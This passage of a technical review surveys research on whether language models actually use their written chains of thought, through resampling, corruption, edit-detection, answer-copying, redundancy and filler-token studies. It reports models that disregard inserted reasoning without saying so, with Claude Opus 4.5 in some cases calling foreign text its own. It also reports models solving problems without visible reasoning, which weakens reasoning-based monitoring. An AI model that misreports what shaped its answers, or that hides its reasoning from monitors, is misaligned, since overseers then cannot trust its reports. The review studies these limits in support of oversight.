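These methods need a lot of computation. Running 100 rollouts for each sentence of a 144-sentence chain requires 14,400 continuations. The chains in *Thought Anchors* averaged about 4,200 tokens, so if a typical rollout covers half that length, analysing a single chain takes around 30 million tokens. Even with 100 rollouts, an answer rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so it is easy to miss a sentence's effect if it is small. Macar and colleagues consider the amount of computation their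 main limitation and think the approach currently suits offline analysis better than live monitoring.

They used a version that needs less compute to study bias in hiring decisions. Qwen3-8B judged eight résumés under names that suggested different genders and ethnicities. For each résumé and name, they generated 500 chains and resampled only once from each sentence, then pooled sentences with similar meanings. On one résumé, a sentence like "But the question is whether he should be interviewed" raised the chance of an interview by 7.5 points. On another, noting that the candidate was bilingual lowered it by 5.9 points.

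Pooling can hide differences between contexts. Macar and colleagues report that describing a candidate as overqualified strongly encouraged rejection, but the sentence "So maybe he's overqualified" slightly raised the chance of an interview on four of the eight résumés. They also estimated that, on average, differences in which sentences appeared accounted for 77.5% of the gap between Black female and White male candidates. That estimate comes from a regression on the original chains, not from resampling, so it is weaker causal evidence than the effects of individual sentences.

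### Whether models notice that their reasoning has changed

A model that can detect edits to its chain of thought might discount them, or change its behaviour because it has detected a test. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested whether four open models (GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model) could detect such edits. They altered half of the chains on three sets of science, mathematics and general exam questions, told the models that a chain might have been altered, and asked whether it had been.

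Accuracy was generally only modestly above the 50% expected from guessing, and the difference was often not significant. On the science and general questions, most results were no better than chance even when the researchers deleted the second half of the chain. Asking for the verdict during the reasoning instead of after it generally didn't help. In early experiments without the warning, accuracy was at chance throughout.

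The models also detected changes in other models' chains about as well as in their own. This suggests that when they did detect a change, they were noticing odd reasoning rather than recognizing that the text wasn't theirs. In a further test, the researchers told the models the type of change and asked them to locate it. The models found an irrelevant inserted step between 42.5% and 89.5% of the time on the general questions, but a paraphrased or deleted step only a few percent of the time. The low figures are partly due to the task itself, since a good paraphrase may leave nothing to find.

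Cywiński, Bussmann and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion in a November 2025 forum post, *Current LLMs seem to rarely detect CoT tampering*. As Napa and colleagues summarize it, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B rarely flagged edits to their reasoning on MATH-500 problems, but were more likely to notice edits that contradicted their instructions or affected a decision.

Some closed models are better at detecting inserted text. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked models about their preferences, such as whether they would choose indie or blockbuster games, and kept the questions that each model answered consistently. They then started the model's reply with reasoning in favour of the other option. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 identified about 35% of these insertions as foreign, and it never labelled its own text as foreign.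 With stronger prompting, it identified 95%. The inserted "thinking" was in the visible reply, because Anthropic doesn't let outsiders edit the model's real reasoning. When models only had to continue an altered conversation, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were the only ones that remarked on the change unprompted.

Accidental clues can also reveal an experiment's design to the model. Wang and colleagues found that their testing software had left hidden formatting tags in some messages. Claude Opus 4.5 cited the tags as a sign that it had not written the text, and removing them changed the results considerably.

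### Disregarding text without reporting it

Claude Opus 4.5 returned to its usual preference in 48.6% of the cases with inserted thinking. In about half of those, or a quarter of all cases, it then said that the inserted text was its own. In another 11%, it identified the text as foreign but followed it anyway. Across all the models and kinds of insertion, how often models resisted the text was almost unrelated to how well they detected it (correlation 0.08).

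The two responses depended on different features of the text. Anthropic's models were much more likely to call the inserted thinking foreign when another model had reworded it, but the rewording had little consistent effect on whether they followed it. Every model was much more likely to resist thinking that argued against its usual preference. A model could do this without recognising the text as foreign. The question still favours its usual answer, so it can drift back to that answer as it continues, just as it might change its mind after a weak argument of its own.

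A model can also react to foreign text internally without being able to say what happened. Cetoli (2026), in *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, replaced every "the" in the answers of 19 open models with an unrelated word as the models wrote them. One answer about the capital of Australia became "Canoeberra is canoeberra", after which the model corrected itself to "Canberra". In all 19 models, the tokens after a swap were on average less predictable to the model than those in a normal answer. Yet fewer than 0.1% of replies said that a word had been substituted. When the models did comment, they usually blamed a typo, a joke or a mistake in the user's question. These edits were to answers, not reasoning. Any language model should also find text harder to predict after an unrelated word, so the drop in predictability shows that the swap affected the model, but not that the model recognized interference.

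G. and Lindsey (2026) provide more direct evidence in *From Simulation to Enaction*. They found that each of five chat models was more certain about the next token when reading its own text than when reading another model's. They also found an internal representation in Llama-3.1-70B of how surprising the latest token was. Pushing the model's hidden states towards high surprise made its next prediction less certain. Text that a model didn't write could therefore make it less committed to its current line of reasoning, although G. and Lindsey did not test this on chains of thought.

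The model used a different mechanism to report an insertion. In one experiment, the researchers asked the same model to think of a food, started its reply with "Haggis is", and asked whether someone else had written the opening. It usually said yes. When they replaced the stored representation of the question with the one from a prompt that asked about haggis, the model stopped reporting an insertion, even if they made the swap just before the verdict. The model seems to have compared the reply with what the question would have led it to write, and only when it had to give a verdict. Swapping only the part of the representation along the directions for surprise and uncertainty did not affect the verdict, while swapping only the rest reproduced the full effect.

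This separation affects how to interpret an edit that leaves the answer unchanged. Experimenters who ask the model whether it noticed the edit, or search the continuation for a comment on it as Jia and Mu did, will miss many cases in which the model discounted the text. A better check would compare the edit with a resampled sentence that makes the same specific claim, but this works only if the model writes such a sentence. If the claim is a false arithmetic step in an easy problem, the model may not write it in 100 tries.

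## When the answer changes because the model copies it

An edit can change a model's answer without the model using any of the reasoning. Suppose a chain of thought ends with "The answer is 24", and an experimenter changes the 24 to 25. If the model answers 25, the edit caused the change, but the model may have copied the last number it read, and it might have done so even if the preceding text were nonsense. An experimenter who treats the final sentence as another reasoning step will conclude that it is the most important step in the chain.

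Gabriel Garcia, an independent researcher, measured this effect in *The Last Word Often Wins* (May 2026). Garcia argues that when chains end with an explicit answer, corruption tests mostly detect where the answer appears, not where the model works it out. The experiments provide good evidence for this in small models that read a finished chain, but much less evidence about models that write their own.

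### Removing the answer line

Garcia gave Qwen 2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, a GSM8K question together with the benchmark's own worked solution, and asked for the answer. The solutions ended with a line such as "The answer is 24". Garcia divided each solution into thirds and corrupted one third at a time by adding one to numbers, swapping operators and exchanging words like "plus" and "minus". The answer line falls in the last third, so corrupting that third also puts a wrong answer at the end. Garcia then repeated the test with a placeholder sentence instead of the answer line. Accuracy, in percent, was:

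| Chain | Intact | First third corrupted | Middle third corrupted | Last third corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With answer line (100 problems) | 97 | 98 | 97 | 21 |
| Answer line replaced (300 problems) | 96 | 94 | 90 | 92 |

Corrupting the last third caused a 76-point drop with the answer line in place and a 4-point drop without it. Once the line was gone, the middle third mattered slightly more than the other two.

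With the question alone, the model got only 6% right, so it needed something from the text. It could evidently make up for damage to any one third by using the other two. The small drops in the second row therefore don't mean that the reasoning was unnecessary.

Most of the other models show the same pattern. For Qwen 2.5-14B, the drop from corrupting the last third shrank from 17 points to 2. For a 7-billion-parameter distillation of DeepSeek-R1 on MATH problems, it shrank from 63 points to 3, and corrupting the middle third then caused a 15-point drop.

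Qwen3-8B is an exception. It lost nothing on the standard chains, whichever third Garcia corrupted, but lost 2.7 points when the last third was corrupted and the answer line was removed. Garcia counts this as support, but copying predicts a smaller loss without the answer line, not a larger one. Garcia also says that the effect of the answer line vanishes at 32 billion parameters. The 32-billion-parameter model lost almost nothing without the line, but the paper reports no matching corruption test with the line in place, so the two conditions can't be compared.

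### Trouble with placeholders

Replacing the answer line with a placeholder also changed the models' answers. Garcia's first placeholder was "Therefore. Let me verify this computation." With this placeholder, Qwen 2.5-7B put a minus sign in front of the right answer on 94 of 100 problems, so it scored 6%. Corrupting the last third then raised its accuracy to 16%. Phi-3-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, also put a minus sign in front of the right answer on 58 problems.

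Garcia switched to "The calculation above gives the result." Qwen 2.5-7B still answered correctly on only 27% of the intact chains, compared with 61% when they had an answer line. Minus signs may again be the main reason. In a similar test without an answer line, the same model scored 32% under strict scoring and 99% when Garcia ignored the sign. Because the baseline was low, Garcia looked only at the 76 problems the model solved in both formats. Corrupting the last third of the chain lowered accuracy on those problems by 97 points with the answer line and 11 points without it.

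Phi-3-mini got 34% right when the chain ended with the correct answer and 90% when a placeholder hid that answer. A correct answer line shouldn't make a model worse, so the format or the scoring probably lowered the first figure.

The main result also depends on the wording. Qwen 2.5-3B scored 96% without the answer line in the experiment above, but 58% in another test that removed the line, and between 61% and 75% with three other filler sentences. The direction of the effect is believable because it was the same in so many versions, but the claim that sensitivity fell by a factor of 19 is much less secure.

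### Crossing the reasoning with the answer line

A second experiment varies the reasoning and the answer line separately. Garcia gave Qwen 2.5-3B 300 GSM8K problems in each of four conditions. Accuracy was:

| | Correct answer line | Wrong answer line |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reasoning | 100% | 40% |
| Wrong reasoning | 95% | 2% |

Qwen3-8B gave nearly the same pattern on 150 problems: 100% and 35% with correct reasoning, and 99% and 5% with wrong reasoning.

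Garcia concludes that the answer line matters far more than the reasoning, since wrong reasoning lowered accuracy by at most 5 points when the line was right. But a model that copies a correct line will score close to 100% whatever comes before it, which leaves almost no room for the reasoning to help. The right-hand column, where the answer line was wrong, is more informative. There, correct reasoning raised the smaller model's accuracy from 2% to 40%, whereas a model that only copied would have scored near zero in both cells. So the answer line had the stronger influence, but the model also used the reasoning, and both effects are easy to see only when the line and the reasoning conflict.

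### Larger models resist a wrong answer line

Garcia ran the combination of correct reasoning and a wrong answer line on more models. These results all come from the same set of 100 GSM8K problems with the same kind of answer line:

| Model | Gave the wrong answer from the line | Gave the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distillation (7B) | 98% | 2% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B before instruction tuning | 90% | 9% |
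| Qwen 2.5-7B | 59% | 41% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 30% | 39% |
| Qwen 2.5-14B | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 1% | 94% |

Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, apparently didn't cause the copying, since the untuned model copied more. Training on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning didn't prevent it.

Garcia's headline comparison is steeper, from 100% at 7 billion parameters to 1% at 32 billion, but the 100% comes from a version of the test with a more forceful wrong-answer line. It also counts answers such as −260 as following a stated 260. Strict scoring lowers the 100% to 30%, although the model never gave the right answer under either scoring rule. With the forceful line, Qwen 2.5-3B followed the wrong answer 63% of the time, Mistral-7B 98%, Qwen3-8B 73% and Qwen3-14B 48%. An earlier run of Qwen 2.5-14B in that format gave 17.5%. Copying therefore depends on more than size, and the newer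 Qwen generation seems to copy more than the older one at the same size.

The 32-billion-parameter result is also some of the best evidence in the study that a model uses the steps in a chain. That model could answer 30 of the 100 problems from the question alone. On the other 70, it got 93% right despite the wrong answer line, and the correct reasoning in the chain is the obvious source of those answers.

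A stated answer has to come last to have much effect. When Garcia moved the wrong answer into a header before the question, Qwen 2.5-7B followed it 2% of the time instead of 59%. The effect also depends on the closing sentence containing an answer. In a different set of chains, a closing sentence that stated the wrong value led the model to that value in 32 of 100 problems, while one with no answer never did.

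The effect also occurs when the answers are words. On 150 common-sense questions with answers such as "grateful", Qwen 2.5-3B followed the wrong answer line 76% of the time. Corrupting the step that stated the answer lowered the model's accuracy from 82% to 29%, while corrupting the step just before it made no difference.

### Chains that never state the answer

Garcia also generated 60 problems with chains that don't give the answer at the end. The early steps extract and name the relevant quantities from the question, and the later steps calculate with them. Phi-3-mini got 80% right with the intact chain and 23% from the question alone. Corrupting the first third of the chain lowered its accuracy to 3%, compared with 72% for the middle third and 70% for the last third.

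This reversal seems to show that the model was using the corrupted steps when it had no answer line to copy. Garcia takes it as further evidence that sensitivity follows the answer text, but the first third of these chains contains the values from which the model has to calculate the answer, not the answer itself. The wrong values must have misled the model, not just deprived it of help, because 3% is far below the 23% that Phi-3-mini managed with no chain.

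Adding an answer line to the same chains brought the copying back. Qwen 2.5-3B answered only 17% of these problems correctly without the line, but 57% when Garcia added a correct one. When the added line was wrong, the model gave that wrong answer 62% of the time.

### Reading a chain and writing one

In nearly all of these experiments, the model reads a finished chain that it did not write. In ordinary use, the model writes the chain itself, including the line that states the answer. Even if it then copies that line into its final reply, the copying doesn't show whether the answer in that line came from the written steps.

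Garcia tried twice to bridge this gap. In one attempt, Qwen 2.5-3B wrote its own solutions to 300 problems and got 147 right. Garcia put a wrong answer line at the end of each correct solution and gave it back to the model. The model followed the wrong line 69% of the time, about as often as with the benchmark's solutions, so it made little difference who wrote the steps. But the model was still reading a finished text whose last line it had not written.

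In the other experiment, Garcia stopped the model at different points in its chain of thought and asked for the answer immediately. Accuracy was 1.5% before the first step, 2% after one step, 14% after two, 27% after three and 56% after the whole chain. Garcia concludes that the model computes its answer step by step as it writes, and ignores the steps only when it reads them back.

The curve makes it unlikely that the model had the answer from the start, at least in a form it could state immediately. It doesn't show that the model used each step, because this is the early-answering test again, and some of the rise could come from copying. When Garcia instead fed the model growing portions of a correct solution, accuracy was 77% after four steps and 99% after the full text, which includes the answer line.

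Garcia describes the experiment with thirds as a re-run of the protocol used by Lanham and colleagues. But after planting a mistake, Lanham and colleagues deleted everything that followed it and had the model continue, so the original answer line was no longer there to copy.

### Which part of a chain matters?

Researchers disagree about where in a chain of thought the important steps are. Much of the disagreement arises because their tests differ in what they leave in place after the altered step and in when the model has to answer.

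| Study | Text after the altered step | When the model answers | Steps that appear to matter most |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Last Word Often Wins*, GSM8K with answer line | The rest of the original chain | After the full chain | The last third |
| Ye and colleagues | None | Immediately | Those around 70% to 85% of the way through |
| Zhao and colleagues | None | Immediately | A few, scattered among decorative steps |
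| Jia and Mu | New steps written by the model | When it finishes | Early ones |
| Scalena and colleagues | None (they cut the chain without altering it) | Immediately | Those up to one sharp rise in confidence |

The bill for crates and packs shows how these designs can lead to different conclusions about the same model. Suppose the chain is "3 × 14 = 42", "5 × 12 = 60", "42 + 60 = 102", "The answer is 102".

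If we corrupt the first line and leave the rest, the model can still read 102 at the end, so the first line appears not to matter. If we corrupt the first line, cut the chain there and ask for an answer, the model may be unable to give 102 with either the original or the corrupted line, so the line again appears to matter little. Corrupting the third line and cutting there will have a large effect if the model repeats the wrong total. But if we corrupt the first line and let the model continue writing, it may carry 47 into the sum and end with 107, which makes the first line look essential. The model could be using every line in the same way in all four tests, even though the results differ.

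This helps to explain the reasoning horizon, the point after which steps stop mattering, according to Ye and colleagues. In their design, the corrupted step is always the last thing the model reads, and Garcia's models copied most from that position. On GSM8K, the effect of corrupting a step peaked before the last step, and for one model it fell to nearly zero after the peak. Copying could also produce this pattern, because once an intact line has given the total, the model can still copy it when a later line is corrupted.

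The True Thinking Score, which measures how much altering a step changes the model's confidence, has a similar weakness. Zhao and colleagues change the numbers in a step and then force an answer. If the step states the result, it will score high when the model simply copies that result. Some of the few steps that scored above 0.7 may have done so for this reason. Excluding every step that contains the final answer would show how many.

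In the continuation test, the model can carry an early error through many new steps. Jia and Mu found that it followed 19.7% of errors when one or two steps remained in the original chain, and 41.0% when nine or more did. So early steps appear more important partly because more steps come after them.

Copying affects this test as well. On MMLU, Gemma-2-9B followed 31.0% of edits that confidently asserted a wrong option, but only 8.5% of those that contradicted a factual premise. The two kinds of edit differ in other ways, but naming an answer probably accounts for some of the gap. In an extreme example, Jia and Mu inserted sentences such as "It is definitively the case that the answer is X" into GSM8K chains, and Llama-3.1-8B wrote nothing further in 97.7% of cases. It apparently took the inserted sentence as the final answer. Jia and Mu labelled these cases as error propagation but left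 them out of their main results, recognizing that stopping there isn't evidence of using the reasoning. Copying is a poor explanation for their strongest result, the 64.5% of wrong numbers that Gemma followed in multistep arithmetic, since most of those numbers would have been intermediate values rather than final answers.

These studies contradict each other less than their conclusions suggest, because they measure different things. Forcing an answer measures what the model can conclude from the text so far, while a continuation test measures how a step changes the text that follows. Neither test supports a general rule about which parts of a chain a developer could delete. The most direct evidence on that question comes from Scalena and colleagues, who stopped models at the sharp rise in confidence and shortened chains by up to 55% with negligible effect on performance.

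### Turning left or right

The same problem arises outside mathematics. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied a driving model at the Chinese car maker Li Auto in *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* The model takes a camera image, writes some short reasoning and then gives a command, such as "turn right" to leave an underground car park. The researchers scored the commands with F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that penalizes both wrong and missed commands.

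First they replaced the model's reasoning for every image with the same text, which describes an exit sign on the right and ends with "Navigation decision: turn right." F1 fell from 72.1 to 11.8. The image and the instruction stayed the same, so the text controlled the command.

The model might only have copied "turn right". To test this, Lin and colleagues reversed the direction words in the decision part of the model's own reasoning for each image and left the scene description unchanged. F1 fell to 16.8. They conclude that the model follows the reasoning and isn't merely matching words.

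The test can't support that conclusion, because the reversal also changes the sentence that states the decision. In the paper's example, the edited text still mentions a left-turn sign for the elevator but now concludes that the car should turn right, much like correct reasoning followed by a wrong answer line. A model that used the sign would turn left, while one that copied the conclusion would turn right, so we would expect copying to produce the collapse in F1.

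In their other task, the model has to output five points on a path towards a target, and the reasoning contains no coordinates to copy. Replacing the reasoning with a fixed text raised the average error only from 1.83 to 2.00 metres. The effect may have been so much smaller because the model had no coordinates to copy, or because it relied more on the image, since plotting a path depends on fine spatial detail.

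The large effect on commands also shows that the model depends heavily on reasoning written before the command, but it can be trained to do the task just as well without it. A version that Lin and colleagues trained without any reasoning scored 73.5, and one that they trained to give the command first and explain it afterwards scored 74.5. Both scored slightly higher than the version that reasoned first.

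A better test would change the sign in the description and remove the sentence that states the decision. Lin and colleagues could run this test on another version of the model, which they trained on shorter reasoning, since their example of that reasoning stops before giving a decision. They also announce controls with random and irrelevant reasoning but report no results from them.

### Three controls

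Garcia recommends three controls for any study that corrupts a chain of thought. The first is to measure accuracy from the question alone, and interpret the corruption results only if the chain clearly raises accuracy above that level. This rules out the possibility that the model ignored the chain and answered from the question.

The second is to record where the chains state their answers. Garcia also advises repeating the test with those statements replaced, which can rule out copying. If the most sensitive position moves when the answer line is replaced, the original result reflected where the answer was placed. Given Garcia's own difficulties, it would be sensible to try several placeholders and check that accuracy on the uncorrupted chains stays high with each.

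The third is to corrupt the beginning, middle and end of the chain separately and report all three results. Otherwise, sensitivity to one stated answer can be mistaken for dependence on the reasoning as a whole. In Garcia's test of Qwen 2.5-3B on GSM8K, corrupting the last third of the chains caused a 76-point drop, but corrupting either of the other two thirds had no effect. If Garcia had corrupted only the last third, the drop would have looked like strong evidence that the model was following the argument.

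## When the answer stays the same although the reasoning was used

Garcia's experiments concern answers that change because the model copies a number. An experimenter can just as easily make the opposite mistake by deleting a step, getting the same answer and concluding that the model didn't use the step, when the model had been using it but had another way to reach the answer.

### Two routes to nineteen

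In the base-16 problem from *Thought Anchors*, the model first counted 20 binary digits for 66666. Suppose its chain goes on with two more steps:

- Step A: the leading 6 is 110 in binary, so it takes three bits, and the other four digits take four bits each, which makes 3 + 16 = 19.
- Step B: in decimal the number is 419,430, which lies between $2^{18}$ (262,144) and $2^{19}$ (524,288), so it has 19 bits.

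Suppose also that the model answers 19 if it can read at least one of these steps and 20 if it can read neither. Deleting only A or only B then leaves the answer at 19, but deleting both changes it to 20.

Let $v$ be 1 when the model answers 19 and 0 when it doesn't, with the available steps in brackets. For step A,

$$\text{necessity} = v(A,B) - v(B) = 1 - 1 = 0 \qquad \text{sufficiency} = v(A) - v(\varnothing) = 1 - 0 = 1$$

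and step B gets the same two values. A study that only measured necessity would call both steps decorative, although the model gets the problem wrong without them.

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, is a way to divide a joint result among the contributors. We add the steps one at a time, in every possible order, and average what each one adds when its turn comes. For $n$ steps, with $\pi$ standing for an order and $\pi_{<i}$ for the steps that come before step $i$ in it,

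$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\big[v(\pi_{<i}, i) - v(\pi_{<i})\big]$$

If A comes first it adds 1, and if it comes second it adds 0, so its Shapley value is ½, and so is B's. Shapley values always add up to the effect of all the steps together, which is 1 here, so they can't all be zero when the chain as a whole has an effect.

They do hide something else, as we can see by comparing this case with one in which the model needs both steps:

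| | Either step is enough | Both steps are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity of each step | 0 | 1 |
| Sufficiency of each step | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value of each step | ½ | ½ |
| Effect of deleting both | 1 | 1 |

The Shapley values are identical, so a study that reports them should also report necessity and sufficiency. These two measures often differ in real chains of thought. Zhao and colleagues found steps that were above average on one and below average on the other, so their True Thinking Score averages both.

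For step B, that average is ½, the same as the Shapley value. Step A would score 1, because the test forces an answer before the model has written B. With three or more steps, the two measures can differ further. Suppose a model turns a word problem into three equations, $x+y=10$, $x-y=4$ and $2x+y=17$, and can't solve the problem without them. Any two of them give $x=7$ and $y=3$. By symmetry, each has a Shapley value of ⅓. Their True Thinking Scores would be 0, ½ and 0. When the model has written only the first equation, it can't answer whether or not that equation is intact. The third equation is redundant when the first two are intact and doesn't help when both are wrong.

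### Overdetermination

Philosophers of causation call this kind of case overdetermination. If two stones hit a window at the same moment, and either alone would have broken it, then removing just one stone would not have saved the window. A simple test that asks what would have happened without each stone therefore wrongly implies that neither broke it. Some versions of Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition of causation address this by asking whether the first stone would have made a difference if nobody had thrown the second. Testing a chain of thought in a perturbed context applies the same idea.

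Preemption is a related case. The first stone breaks the window, and the second flies through the empty frame a moment later. Only the first caused the break, though the second would have broken the window if the first had missed. A model might likewise take 19 from step A and use step B only if A is missing. Every deletion would then give the same result as in the overdetermined case, so these tests can't show which step the model used in the original run.

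To find redundancy of either kind, the experimenter has to remove several steps together. A chain of 144 sentences has 10,296 pairs, and testing them all would still miss a result that appears three times. Fewer tests are needed if the experimenter groups the steps by what they establish and deletes every step that gives 19, or estimates Shapley values from a random sample of orders. The experimenter can instead change every 19 to the same wrong number, so that no correct copy is left to contradict it. Yee and colleagues' results with GPT-4 suggest that changing every copy matters, since the model recovered least often when the wrong value appeared twice.

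Deleting many steps can also change the answer by making the chain incoherent. A fair comparison would delete the same number of other steps. If the answer changes only when A and B are deleted, their content is probably the reason.

### The thousand-routes argument

Basu and Chakraborty anticipated the objection that redundancy could explain their low necessity scores. They suppose that a model has $k$ independent routes to the answer, each sufficient alone. Deleting one step can break at most one route in $k$, so they conclude that necessity is at most $1/k$. GPT-5.4 had a necessity of 0.1% on film reviews, which they say would require at least 1,000 routes. They reject redundancy as an explanation because judging that a review is negative doesn't take that many lines of reasoning.

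Their own inequality gives the opposite bound:

$$\text{necessity} \le \frac{1}{k} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad k \le \frac{1}{\text{necessity}} = \frac{1}{0.001} = 1000$$

This means that the model has at most 1,000 routes, so it could have only two. The paper states the formula correctly but reverses it when putting in the number for GPT-5.4.

Using $1/k$ to estimate the number of routes is also a problem, because breaking one of $k$ routes doesn't necessarily change the answer one time in $k$. In the base-16 example, $k$ is 2, but no single deletion changes the answer, so necessity is 0 rather than ½. It would be ½ only if the model picked one of its routes at random and couldn't switch when that route was broken, in which case the routes wouldn't be backups for each other.

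So two sufficient routes are enough to explain a necessity of zero, and a mixture of steps with and without a backup can produce values above zero. Basu and Chakraborty read MiniMax's 37% on film reviews as about three routes per review, but it could equally mean that 37% of the sentences had no backup and the rest had one. If GPT-5.4's chains had about five sentences, like the one printed in the paper, its 0.1% would amount to two or three changed answers in roughly 2,000 deletions.

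The paper goes on to say that information theory makes the argument stronger. It defines the information in step $s_i$ as

$$\mathcal{I}_i = I(s_i;\, y \mid x,\, s_{\setminus i})$$

which is how much the step reveals about the answer $y$ to someone who already has the question $x$ and all the other steps. For step A this is zero, because B has already given the answer, and for B it is zero because of A. Together they settle the answer. The formula has the same blind spot as single deletions.

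GPT-5.4 may well have made no use of its written reasoning about film reviews, because it could read the reviews themselves on every request. One review, for example, called its film "very, very slow". This is a good reason to doubt that the model used its reasoning, but it has nothing to do with counting routes.

### When the question is enough

The question can act as a backup for the whole chain, and the experimenter can't usually delete it, because the task would no longer make sense. The question-only control measures how good this backup is. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia writes the required gap in accuracy as

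$$\mathrm{acc}(\text{question and chain}) - \mathrm{acc}(\text{question only}) > \varepsilon_{\min}$$

where $\varepsilon_{\min}$ is a gap big enough to matter, and a statistical test has to rule out that the two accuracies are equal.To see why the gap matters, suppose that a model can answer 95% of a set of problems without a chain, and that it always keeps those answers when someone corrupts the chain. The corruption can then change at most 5% of all answers, even if the model depends completely on its reasoning in every other problem. If 3% of the answers change, the test seems to show that the chain hardly matters. But those changes all come from the 5% of problems where the model needed it, so the rate there is $0.03/0.05 = 60\%$.

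A model may use its chain of thought on an easy problem and still give the same answer when the chain is altered. Someone who knows that 12 × 12 is 144 can read the result off a page, but will still give the right answer if the page has a misprint. That wouldn't tell us what the person does with a multiplication that is too hard to do mentally.

Garcia's condition concerns averages, so a set of problems can meet it and still contain many that the model can solve from the question alone. Running the control on each problem is better. For the synthetic problems without an answer line, Garcia kept only those with question-only accuracy below 50% over three runs, which means at most one right answer. This filter is loose, because a problem that the model solves half the time without a chain would pass half the time, and one that it solves 30% of the time would pass in 78% of cases. Bürger and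 colleagues used a much stricter cutoff of 1% in their diagnosis experiments. With a strict cutoff, the results apply only to problems that are hard for the model.

### What current models solve without writing

Tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) suggest that experimenters also have to repeat the control for each new model. 凤凰网 explains that AISI's 40-minute figure for GPT-6 Astra is an estimate of how hard the problems are, not how long the model spends on them.

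Jeffrey Wang and colleagues at OpenAI linked unwritten reasoning to better text prediction, which they measured by perplexity, where lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain about the next token, on average, as if eight tokens were equally likely. They also found that some changes to a model's architecture help. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, the blogger draganover (2026) collects more evidence for the link with perplexity and cites a news report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer. A looped transformer runs the same layers several times for each token, so it can do more operations in sequence before it has to write anything.

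Some standard benchmarks are now too easy for perturbation tests of the strongest models. Without any written reasoning, GPT-6 Astra gets 97% right on GSM1k, a newer set of problems in the style of GSM8K, and 89% on GPQA Diamond. GPT-5.5 got 84% and 64% on the same benchmarks. If someone corrupted Astra's reasoning on grade-school word problems, we would expect its answers to stay the same, whatever role its reasoning plays in other tasks.

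This ability is very uneven, however. Astra solves only 31% of sudoku puzzles without writing out its reasoning, and 15% of KenKen puzzles, which combine a number grid with arithmetic. A question-only control on one kind of problem is therefore weak evidence about another kind. The unevenness also makes any single figure in minutes uncertain. Using 31 sets of short-answer questions, analysts estimated that Astra succeeds half the time on tasks about two and a half hours long. The estimate fell to 9 minutes when they left out the sets on which its accuracy hardly varied. The 40-minute figure therefore doesn't establish that a 30-minute problem of some other kind can be solved without a chain.

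### Extra tokens as room to compute

A question-only control, with no text between question and answer, can underestimate what a model can do without reasoning in words, because it also removes the extra token positions that a chain supplies. Commenters on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, explain how filler tokens in those positions can help. The filler is a fixed part of the prompt, so the model doesn't encode anything in the choice of tokens. But at each filler position the model can do some computation on the question and store the results in hidden states, which it can attend to when it produces its answer. Filler before the question can't help in this way, since tokens only have access to what precedes them.

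In *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), Pfau and colleagues trained small transformers on artificial tasks, such as deciding whether any three items in a list add up to zero, and found that a row of dots could replace a written chain of thought. This task suits filler because the model can check many triples in parallel. But the models only learned to use the dots with carefully designed training. Commercial models of the time, including Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, did no better with filler on ordinary benchmarks, which matches the 2023 filler test. The paper left open whether larger models might benefit from filler.

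Some language models answer more accurately when the prompt includes filler text. Claude Opus 4.5 had to answer about 900 fairly easy competition problems immediately, and got 45% right. When the prompt added the numbers from 1 to 300 after the problem, it got 51%. Repeating the problem several times gave the same improvement, and so did 300 words of dummy Latin. The prompt explained that the filler would give the model extra space, but the gain didn't require this explanation. The model still got 51% when the prompt called the numbers "distractor tokens", and 50% with no explanation. Claude 3 Opus, released in 2024, was the earliest model to show a measurable gain.

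The effect is larger in GPT-6 Astra. Counting to 500 with no hidden reasoning tokens raised its accuracy on competition mathematics by 12 points, from 77%. The gain on GPQA Diamond was about 4 points. But on one set of numerical questions about strategic behaviour, ten filler tokens lowered Astra's accuracy by 14 points. Some models don't seem to benefit from filler. For example, a commenter at Redwood Research found no significant gain with DeepSeek V3.

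With 12,000 tokens to reason in, Opus 4.5 solved about 91% of the same problems, a gain of about 46 points. Filler added about 6 points, or an eighth as much. The comparison is rough because the two texts differ greatly in length, but most of the benefit evidently depends on what the model writes.

Because a step's tokens give the model extra room to compute, it matters how experimenters alter the step. If they change its numbers but keep its length, the model keeps all the positions and can continue any computation it does there. The step may then look decorative even if the model would do worse without those tokens. Deleting the step removes both its content and its positions, while replacing it with filler of equal length removes only the content. If the answer stays the same with filler but changes after deletion, that would suggest the model needed the positions but not the content.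 Such a step is decorative by the usual definition, since its content has no effect, but a developer who deleted it to save tokens could lose accuracy.

### Effects too small to change the answer

Redundancy and strong models are not the only reasons for unchanged answers. Some tests would miss a real effect because of how they count.

Researchers most often miss that a model used its reasoning because they record only whether the answer changed. Suppose a model judging a film review writes five sentences, and each raises the logit of "negative" by 1 relative to "positive". With all five sentences, the difference is 5 and the probability of "negative" is 0.993. Removing any one sentence lowers the probability to 0.982. Removing any four lowers it to 0.73, so "negative" is still the most likely answer. The two answers become equally likely only when all five sentences are removed.

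A deletion test at temperature 0, where the program always takes the most likely token, would give this model a necessity of 0% and a sufficiency of 100%, even though it uses every sentence. The model has no complete backup route, only evidence that adds up across sentences. GPT-5.4 had similar figures on film reviews, 0.1% and 98.2%, though a simpler explanation there is that it could answer from the review itself. In the example, recording the answer's probability or logit lead would reveal the effect. Deleting a sentence lowers the probability by 0.011, above the 0.005 that Zhao and colleagues treat as near zero, and removes 20% of the logit lead.

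Basu and Chakraborty prove that their necessity measure equals the average causal effect of a step when the model runs at temperature 0. This result holds for changes to the answer when all the other steps are in place, but it doesn't rule out effects on the model's confidence or effects that appear only when another step is missing.

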